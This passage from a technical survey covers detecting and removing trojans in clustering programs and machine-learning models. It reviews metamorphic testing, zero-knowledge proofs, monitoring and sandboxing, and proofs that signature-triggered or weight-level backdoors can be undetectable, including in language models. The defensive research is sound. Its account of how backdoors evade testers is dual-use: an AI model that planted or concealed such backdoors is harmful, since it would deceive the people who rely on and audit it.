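For a self-organising map, the trusted copy must also match the starting weights and the order of the records. These weights affect the map's quality as well as its layout. In *Initialization of Self-Organizing Maps* (2012), maps with 20 nodes trained on one spiral-shaped dataset left between 2.0% and 6.3% of the variance unexplained, depending on the random starting weights.

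Starting from the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, would remove this source of variation, because anyone with the data can calculate them. This left 3.3% unexplained on the spiral. But with 50 nodes on a horseshoe-shaped dataset it left 1.3%, more than the worst random start, so a user may have to accept a poorer map to get one that is easier to check. *A Deterministic Self-Organizing Map Approach and its Application on Satellite Data* (2018) proposes a variant with no randomness. This would suit someone choosing a new program, but it is a different algorithm and can't serve as the trusted copy of a standard map.

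Deep clustering may not be exactly repeatable even with the same seed. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Alahmari and others trained an image network in TensorFlow and could not get identical results, even after setting the random seeds and turning off the graphics-processor options known to cause variation. A defender therefore can't treat every mismatch as a sign of a trojan and has to compare the suspect run with a set of clean runs, which is slow and much less sensitive than checking for an exact match. If the system runs k-means on a finished encoder's output, the defender can at least repeat that last step exactly.

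### Changing the data in ways that should not matter

Metamorphic testing needs no trusted copy of the program. The defender runs the suspect program twice, the second time on altered data, and checks whether the two answers are related as they should be. *METTLE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that calculates sines. Few people know the sine of an arbitrary angle, but sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so a program that gives different answers for them must be wrong.

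K-means has several exact relations of this kind, provided the starting centroids change along with the data. The six-point example illustrates them. Its centroids were at (1, 2) and (10, 2), and the squared distances from the points to their centroids summed to 16.

- **Reordering the records** changes nothing, apart from rounding and ties.
- **Duplicating every record** leaves the centroids in place and doubles the cost to 32.
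- **Doubling every value** moves the centroids to (2, 4) and (20, 4) and multiplies the cost by four, to 64.

The last relation applies only if every column changes by the same factor. Dividing just the first column by 10 would bring the left and right groups so close together that a different grouping would have a lower objective value.

Xie and colleagues wrote 11 relations, based on what users would expect of a clustering program, and used them to test six programs from Weka. Duplication was not among the relations. They ran 100 trials per relation on each program, using artificial data with 50 to 200 records, mostly in three compact groups. The table gives some of the results for k-means.

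| Change to the data | Trials in which records changed group unexpectedly | Average share of records affected in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the records | 5 | 19% |
| Reorder, but keep the same starting centroids | 0 | – |
| Multiply all values by the same number | 0 | – |
| Rotate the data | 57 | 4% |
| Move every record halfway to its centroid | 26 | 50% |
| Add a column that states each record's group | 36 | 46% |
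| Add a distant outlier | 11 | 12% |

Several of these failures are normal behaviour for k-means. Moving the records closer to their centroids should make the groups more obvious, but in 26 trials the program settled too early on a poor answer, merging two groups and splitting the third. A defender who treated every broken expectation as a sign of a trojan would constantly raise false alarms. The exact relations are more useful. With the same starting centroids, reordering the records never changed the result, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, at least on data this simple.

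Rotation also shouldn't affect k-means, because it leaves all distances unchanged, but it did. Xie and colleagues read the code to find out why and discovered that the program rescales each column to run from 0 to 1 before measuring distances. Rotation changes the range of each column, so the rescaled distances change too. The same toolkit, and apparently the same kind of rescaling, spoiled the DNA results.

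This result is encouraging for defenders because a black-box check on the assignments revealed program behaviour that users were unlikely to know about. But it took the source code to show that the cause was harmless. The rescaling also affected ordinary data, whereas a trojan would not.

Xie and colleagues did not test a program with a trojan, but their method could in principle catch one whose trigger does not survive the change to the data. In Geigel's k-means attack, the payload activates only if a centroid lands in a particular place, and doubling every value would move the centroid. If the payload altered the assignments, the defender would see the original and doubled runs disagree, even without knowing the trigger. The defender would have to run every real batch twice, because the method can expose the trojan only on data that contains the trigger. A trigger based on proportions,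 such as the relative sizes of the clusters, would survive both doubling and duplication.

Fewer exact relations hold for the other learners. Duplicating the records gives a self-organising map a different sequence of training steps, and the groups ART-1 forms depend on input order by design.

### Proofs that the right program ran

Rerunning a job is not always possible, for example if a company clusters private data that its customers are not allowed to see. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company show that a specified program produced the answer, without revealing the data. *PAC to the Future* (Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) builds such proofs for k-means and focuses mainly on privacy. The company adds random noise to the centroids before releasing them, and the proof shows that it calculated both the centroids and the noise correctly.

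The method leaves a program very little freedom. It turns the calculation into a fixed circuit before any data arrive, so the number of passes can't depend on the data. Repetto and colleagues chose a number of passes after which k-means has probably settled. They use the first k records as the starting centroids, and any other randomness comes from the person checking the proof. A program bound by these rules could not secretly select between the two answers for the square.

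The drawback is the amount of computation the method needs. The experiments used a database of 1,000 records and clustered 500 of them at a time. The number of processor steps grew linearly with the number of clusters and the number of k-means runs, which is as good as could be expected. Repetto and colleagues consider the method feasible for small to medium applications. Geigel's k-means tests on the KEGG data had about 85 times as many records.

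An earlier scheme, *VeriML* (2019), reduces the work of checking which centroid is nearest. The server supplies the shortest distance, and the circuit subtracts the record's distance to each centroid from that value. The supplied distance is correct if one result is zero and all the others are negative. Taken literally, this rule would reject a record equally far from its two nearest centroids, because two of the results would be zero.

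These proofs show only that a specified program ran. If that program contains a trojan, the proof will certify the trojan's answers too. Somebody therefore has to inspect the program once, after which any number of customers can rely on the inspection. A proof also doesn't cover anything else the company's computer did at the time.

### When the clusters are right and the payload acts elsewhere

No check of the clusters can detect a payload that acts only outside them, as Geigel's payloads do. Going by their titles in Geigel's thesis, some add a new administrator or a user without a password, one opens a connection to another computer, and one starts the calculator, a common way to demonstrate an attack harmlessly. All of these actions should leave traces in the computer's records.

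| Record | An ordinary clustering run on local data | A possible sign of a payload |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | The program and its own worker processes | It starts a command shell or an unrelated program |
| Files | It reads the data and its libraries, and writes the results | It changes the list of user accounts |
| Network | No connections | It contacts an outside computer |
| Timing | Depends on the data, the settings and the machine's load | An unexplained delay after the clusters are ready |

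Clustering suits this kind of monitoring because an ordinary run does so little. An extra connection would be hard to notice in a web browser, which contacts hundreds of computers a day. But a k-means program working on a local file has no reason to contact any, so a single connection could justify an investigation. Some harmless programs do check for updates or report usage statistics, so the defender should first record what a clean copy does.

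A payload that arrives hidden in the data may leave another trace. Modern operating systems normally block instructions from running in memory that holds data, so the program may have to request permission, and a monitor can log the request. Programs that compile parts of their code as they run make the same request for legitimate reasons, so this sign also has to be compared with the behaviour of a clean copy.

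Timing is the weakest of these records because it varies so much even without a trojan. Bertrand and colleagues found that, on one dataset, scikit-learn's k-means took 13 times as long with 128 threads as with a single thread. Yin, Neamtiu and colleagues repeatedly ran R's version of affinity propagation, another clustering method, with the same data and settings. On one dataset, it stopped after anywhere from 388 to 1,000 passes because R adds a little random noise to the data.

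Someone looking for trojans could also easily mistake a measurement error for hidden activity. Bertrand and colleagues measured energy use as well, and for Ward's method on one dataset, memory seemed to use far too much energy compared with the processor. They suspect that the processor's energy counter reached its maximum and restarted from zero twice during a 40-minute experiment, while their software allowed for only one restart.

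Before the trigger arrives, the monitor may have nothing to record, because while the added code is only reading the clusters, it opens no files, makes no connections and starts no programs. The check also takes almost no time. With 42,730 records, two clusters and ten passes, k-means calculates about 855,000 distances, and checking the positions of two centroids takes about as much work as calculating two more. If the whole run lasts a second, the check adds roughly two millionths of a second, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation in running time.

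A trial period without suspicious behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a program is safe, for the same reason that random testing is. Monitoring has to continue for as long as the program is in use. The records should go to a different computer, because a payload that creates an administrator account may let the attacker delete them.

Before activation, the defender can compare the program file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file does, with the one the publisher lists. This takes seconds and doesn't require reading the code. It detects tampering that happened after publication, but if the trojan was already in the publisher's version, the fingerprints will match.

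Restricting the program may be more effective than watching it. A clustering program seldom needs network access or permission to change anything except its output file, so the defender can run it in an isolated environment that denies both. A payload that tries to contact another computer or add an account should then fail even if nobody is watching, and the refused request is a clear symptom.

The clusters still leave the isolated environment, and they can carry a message, like the 20 bits hidden in the twenty squares. If the defender fixes the starting centroids and the tie-breaking rule and reruns a trusted copy of k-means on the same data, any such message will show up as a mismatch between the two results.

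## What has been proved about undetectable trojans

Random tests will miss a trojan if its trigger is rare enough. For some trojans, provably no practical way of choosing tests would find them either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) first proved this, and precisely defined "undetectable", in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

A trojan is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester who can only send inputs and read outputs can tell the compromised model from a clean one. Suppose the tester is a program that ends by answering "compromised" or "clean". The definition requires that the difference

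P(answers "compromised" when the trojan is there) − P(answers "compromised" when it isn't)

is negligible. "Efficient" and "negligible" both refer to a number n, the security parameter, which sets the length of the attacker's secret key. The running time of an efficient tester grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A negligible difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fraction of that kind. White-box undetectability is the same requirement for a tester who also sees the complete model, including its weights.

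The black-box definition covers only inputs and outputs, so a tester could still detect a trojan by noticing that the program has opened a network connection. The definition also applies only to testers who have never received a triggered input. A tester who receives one can still find the trojan by comparing the program with a trusted copy.

### A signature as the trigger

A digital signature uses two keys. The owner of the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. Software publishers use signatures to show that an update is genuine.

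Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use a valid digital signature as the trigger. If the input contains a message with a valid signature, the attacker decides the compromised model's output. Otherwise, the original model answers. The compromised model contains only the public key. Their example is a company that trains a loan classifier for a bank and then sells applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

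In this construction, the clean and compromised models give the same answer to every input without a valid signature, so a tester who found an input on which they differ would have forged a signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding such an input, even for a tester who can read the code. However, that tester would probably notice the signature check and could conclude from it that the model has a trojan, which querying the model would not reveal.

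The signature's second advantage for the attacker is that a defender who captures triggered inputs can replay them but can't make new ones. With a simpler trigger, such as a fixed pattern, the defender could work out the pattern from a few captured inputs and make more.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version for images that puts a separate signature checker beside an ordinary image classifier. The attacker doesn't interfere with the classifier's training, so its accuracy on ordinary images stays the same. Retraining a compromised network for a while may not remove the trojan. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged.

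### When the tester can see the weights

The same paper has two stronger results, for networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient tester can then tell the resulting network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. Unlike the signature trigger, this one is easy to copy, because the same secret change works on every input.

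In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that one of these constructions gives the attacker no special power. The trojan is undetectable, but someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's do.

Later work extends the white-box results to larger networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this approach is far from practical and requires even clean models to contain scrambled circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) covers convolutional networks and transformers.

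In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted trojans in image classifiers that somebody else had already trained. On one standard set of images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

The proof compares the compromised network with a copy of the original with a little random noise in its weights, and assumes that this copy gives the same answers as the original. But on the same images, the compromised networks were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. A difference of several points is easy to measure with labelled data. Either the noise reduces accuracy, or the guarantee, which holds in the limit of large networks, is weaker at realistic sizes.

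The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues is the most relevant to clustering, because it doesn't involve labels at all. It applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers that shrinks the input and stays fixed during training.
- The later layers neither stretch nor compress distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

The attacker chooses the matrix together with a secret list of numbers. Adding this list to an input gives a different input with almost the same output. Nobody without the secret can efficiently find such a pair of inputs.

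If the matrix shrinks n numbers to m, the advantage of any test, even one with unlimited computing time, is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Shrinking 10,000 columns to 100 gives a bound of roughly 0.1, which is small but not negligible. The attacker's advantage over everyone else in producing such pairs grows roughly as 2^(n/m), which is 2¹⁰⁰ in this example.

People also use random matrices to shrink records before running k-means, because this keeps the distances between records about the same. Bogdanov and colleagues don't discuss clustering, but their attack seems to apply to it. Two very different records with almost the same shrunken version will nearly always join the same cluster, so an attacker could place a malware sample among harmless programs. The attack changes only how the matrix is generated, so defenders can remove the trojan by generating the matrix themselves.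 If such a pair turns up in the data, it is strong evidence of tampering, since nobody could have found it by chance.

### Do the hardness assumptions still hold?

The results that depend on cryptography all assume that certain problems are too hard to solve. Several rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal research version of its Claude model. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack problems on structured lattices, which underlie the current US standards for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

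According to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), the new attack on the standards needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers and no attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG expects the new attack to improve soon.

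The lattice-based trojans of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues depend on the hardness of arbitrary lattices, so the new attack doesn't affect them. If anything, the case for assuming this hardness is now stronger. The trojans of Choudhary and colleagues depend instead on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many columns of random numbers.

The signature trojan rests on the safest assumption, requiring only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. If someone broke one signature scheme, the attacker could switch to another. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also found weaknesses unrelated to the four papers, but that as of 5 December there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in practice.

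### Does the signature result carry over to clustering?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues state their theorem for supervised learning, where the model learns from labelled examples. There is an argument that it extends to clustering, but no published theorem. The proof never uses the labels, so the extension depends on four conditions that have little to do with them.

First, the tester can only send queries. This is true for the customer of a remote service that returns only group numbers, but usually not for someone who runs k-means locally, because the program also reports its centroids.

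Second, the input must have room for a signature, and a common type of signature is 512 bits long. Suppose the data have two columns of whole numbers, one from 2 to 116 and the other from 1 to 606, much like Geigel's KEGG data. There are 115 × 606 = 69,690 possible rows, so a row holds only about 16 bits and can't contain a signature. But a clustering program receives a whole dataset at once, and a dataset of 42,730 rows holds almost 700,000 bits, more than enough for a signature.

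Third, the program must be able to hold a hidden check, which any ordinary program can do. Fourth, nobody can be able to forge signatures, and this condition is the same whether the program classifies loans or clusters customers.

All four conditions hold for a remote service that clusters whatever dataset the customer uploads. Random starting points don't help the tester, because on any dataset without a valid signature, the clean and compromised programs give each possible answer with the same probability. The argument therefore looks sound for such a service, and its customers can't rule out a trojan by querying it, however many datasets they try.

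### Using only the centroids

For k-means with visible centroids, the first condition fails, and the defender can make the third fail too. The fitted model for the six-point example consists of four numbers, the coordinates of the centroids (1, 2) and (10, 2). A defender can copy them and write a few lines of new code to assign each new record to the nearest centroid, so any hidden check in the original program never runs. The defender should copy the numbers as plain text, since some file formats for saved models can run code when opened.

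A list of centroids can hold one kind of hidden rule. An attacker could add a centroid in a region with no ordinary records, so that only triggered records join its group. But a centroid with no members is easy to notice. The attacker could also have moved the centroids during fitting, if the data already contained the trigger. The defender then has to recalculate the means or rerun the fitting with a trusted copy of the code, because the new code protects only later assignments.

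The same approach works for a self-organising map or an ART-1 network if the defender rewrites the rule for assigning records. It doesn't work for deep clustering, because the encoder's weights may contain the check, and the defender's new code would still run those weights. Neural networks can imitate any logic circuit, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that a lattice-based signature check needs only about four layers.

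### Testing every possible row

With only 69,690 possible rows, a defender can test them all. Suppose a fitted two-cluster model assigns each row separately and returns only the group number. In a sound k-means model, a straight line separates the two groups. If a trojan reassigned a single row from well inside one group, that row would be on the wrong side of the line for its new group, so the defender could detect the change without a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

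This test finds every trigger that is a single row in the ordinary range and clearly changes that row's group. The defender should reject rows outside the range, because the test doesn't cover them. The program must also answer each query independently. If its answers depend on earlier queries, the trigger could be a sequence of rows, and the number of tests needed grows very quickly with the sequence's length.

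| Rows in the trigger | Possible sequences | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69,690 | 70 seconds |
| 2 | 4.9 billion | 56 days |
| 3 | 340 trillion | 10,700 years |
| 42,730 (a whole dataset) | A number with about 207,000 digits | Impossible |

A trigger that depends on a whole dataset isn't always this hard to find. In Geigel's k-means attack, the hidden code checks where a centroid lands. A tester could put a centroid at any position by submitting a tight group of made-up records there, and 69,690 runs would cover every whole-number position in the range. One of these runs might trigger the hidden code, although without the attacker's records it would have nothing sensible to execute and might crash. An attacker who used a signature would avoid being found this way.

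### Testing for poisoned training data

Other limits on detection don't depend on cryptography. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) ask whether a detector can tell if an attacker has replaced some of the training data. They measure the detector's error as the average of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate, so guessing has an error of 1/2.

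If the number of possible records is infinite, no detector can guarantee an error below 1/2 against every attacker. This has been proved even for a detector that sees the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean records. The theorem allows any training method and treats a label, if there is one, as part of the record, so it applies to clustering without modification.

If there are only K possible records, the detector may succeed, but to guarantee an error of at most α it needs at least

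N ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √[(ln 2α)²/4 + (βK − 1) · ln(1/(2α))]

training records. Here β is the largest overlap allowed between the clean distribution and the attacker's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions.

The birthday problem explains why a limit like this exists. Suppose clean records are spread evenly over all 69,690 rows, and the attacker draws records from a secret set of about 70 rows, which makes β about 0.001. Each of the attacker's records looks normal, so only repeats reveal the attack. Repeats take a while to appear, just as it takes a roomful of people before two are likely to share a birthday.

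For these 69,690 rows and an error of 10%, the formula gives a minimum of 10 records. Pichler and colleagues calculate minimums of 10⁵ records for a heart disease dataset and 10¹¹⁶ for black-and-white images of handwritten digits.

A second theorem gives a number of records that is always enough. For the 69,690 rows, that number is about 34 billion if the attacker has replaced all the data, and 400 times that if the attacker has replaced 5%. The KEGG dataset has 53,414 records, which falls between the limits set by the two theorems, so they don't settle whether a universal detector could work on it.

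These limits apply to detectors that must work against every possible attacker, including one who knows how the detector works. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in particular cases. If none of the attacker's records could occur as ordinary ones, β is 0 and the lower limit disappears. Most of Geigel's payloads come close to this, so a simple range check would have caught them.

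### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A defender who receives a particular input has an easier task than one who must judge the model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean model that sorts inputs into two classes.
2. Chance picks one ordinary input as the trigger.
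3. The attacker alters the model so that its answer to the trigger changes, along with its answers to at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

Whether the defender can win depends on the VC dimension V, the largest number of points that models of the permitted type can divide into two classes in every possible way. If ε is much smaller than 1/V, a defender with unlimited computing time will nearly always win.

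To check an input, the defender draws random inputs, records the suspect model's answers, and trains a new model on these pairs. The new model then predicts the answer for the input being checked. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes the majority answer. Each sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs, so most of the new models don't learn the alteration. If the majority answer differs from the suspect model's, the input is probably the trigger.

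This suits clustering because the defender doesn't need the true labels. With two clusters and two columns, k-means separates the groups with a straight line, and V is 3. If the attacker has altered 1 input in 10,000, the proof uses samples of about 2,000 records. With enough repeats, the defender's chance of error is then at most 3V/2,000, or 0.45%. For images of 784 pixels, V is 785 and the same calculation gives no guarantee. To guarantee an error below 1%, the altered inputs would have to be rarer than about 1 in 1.2 million.

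The weak point is that the trigger is chosen at random, whereas real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that defence is impossible in their game if the attacker may choose the trigger. For example, an attacker could pick a record almost exactly halfway between two centroids. A sound model might put it in either group, so the defender cannot tell which answer is the altered one.

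The defender also provably can't win efficiently if the model may be any program of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This result covers a clustering program that hides its workings, but not a list of centroids.

Some defences need much less computation than training new models. A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. If every input is equally likely, the defender only has to count the tests applied to the suspicious input, because a special case for a rare input needs an unusually long series. The defender has to see the tree to do this, so it isn't a black-box check.

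### Removing a trojan without finding it

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on neutralising trojans without detecting them first. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that this is sometimes possible. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last digit, but gets 15% of questions wrong. To find 3 + 4 without asking for it directly, the user picks a random digit, say 6, and asks for 3 + 6, which is 9, and 4 − 6, which is 8 because counting down from 0 wraps round to 9. The user then asks for 9 + 8, which is 17, so the answer is 7. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with other random digits and taking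 the most common result almost always gives the correct answer.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this to models whose correct output is close to a linear function of the input. To estimate the correct output for a suspicious record, the defender runs the model on random points along a line through that record, extrapolates from the outputs to the record, and takes the median over many lines. The attacker may have corrupted the model's output for the record, but couldn't have corrupted its outputs for many of the random points without making the model noticeably inaccurate.

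The same trick works on k-means with two clusters if the program returns distances as well as group numbers. The squared distance to one centroid minus the squared distance to the other is exactly linear. In the six-point example this difference is 18x − 99, where x is the first coordinate, and a negative value means that the left centroid is nearer. Suppose a trojan gives a false answer for the record (4, 2). The defender asks about (6, 2) and (8, 2) instead and calculates differences of 9 and 45. The difference falls by 36 each time x falls by 2, so at (4, 2) it must be 9 − 36 = −27, and the record belongs on the left. In practice, it would be simpler to calculate the centroids from the exact distances.

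The general method can magnify errors by a factor of 20 times the number of columns, so with 784 columns the suspect model's error has to be about 1/16,000 of the error allowed in the final answer. Another version magnifies errors less, but assumes that the noise in the true labels isn't malicious. There are also methods for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

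No such method can work for every kind of data. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about the data, removing a trojan would in general take at least as much computation as training a new model. This hardly matters for k-means, because a fresh run takes little computation. It matters much more for deep clustering, where training is slow, but nobody knows a simple formula that the correct clusters should follow. Before starting, the defender also has to confirm that the suspect model is accurate on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues consider this easy because it needs only a small labelled sample, but most people who use clustering don't have one.
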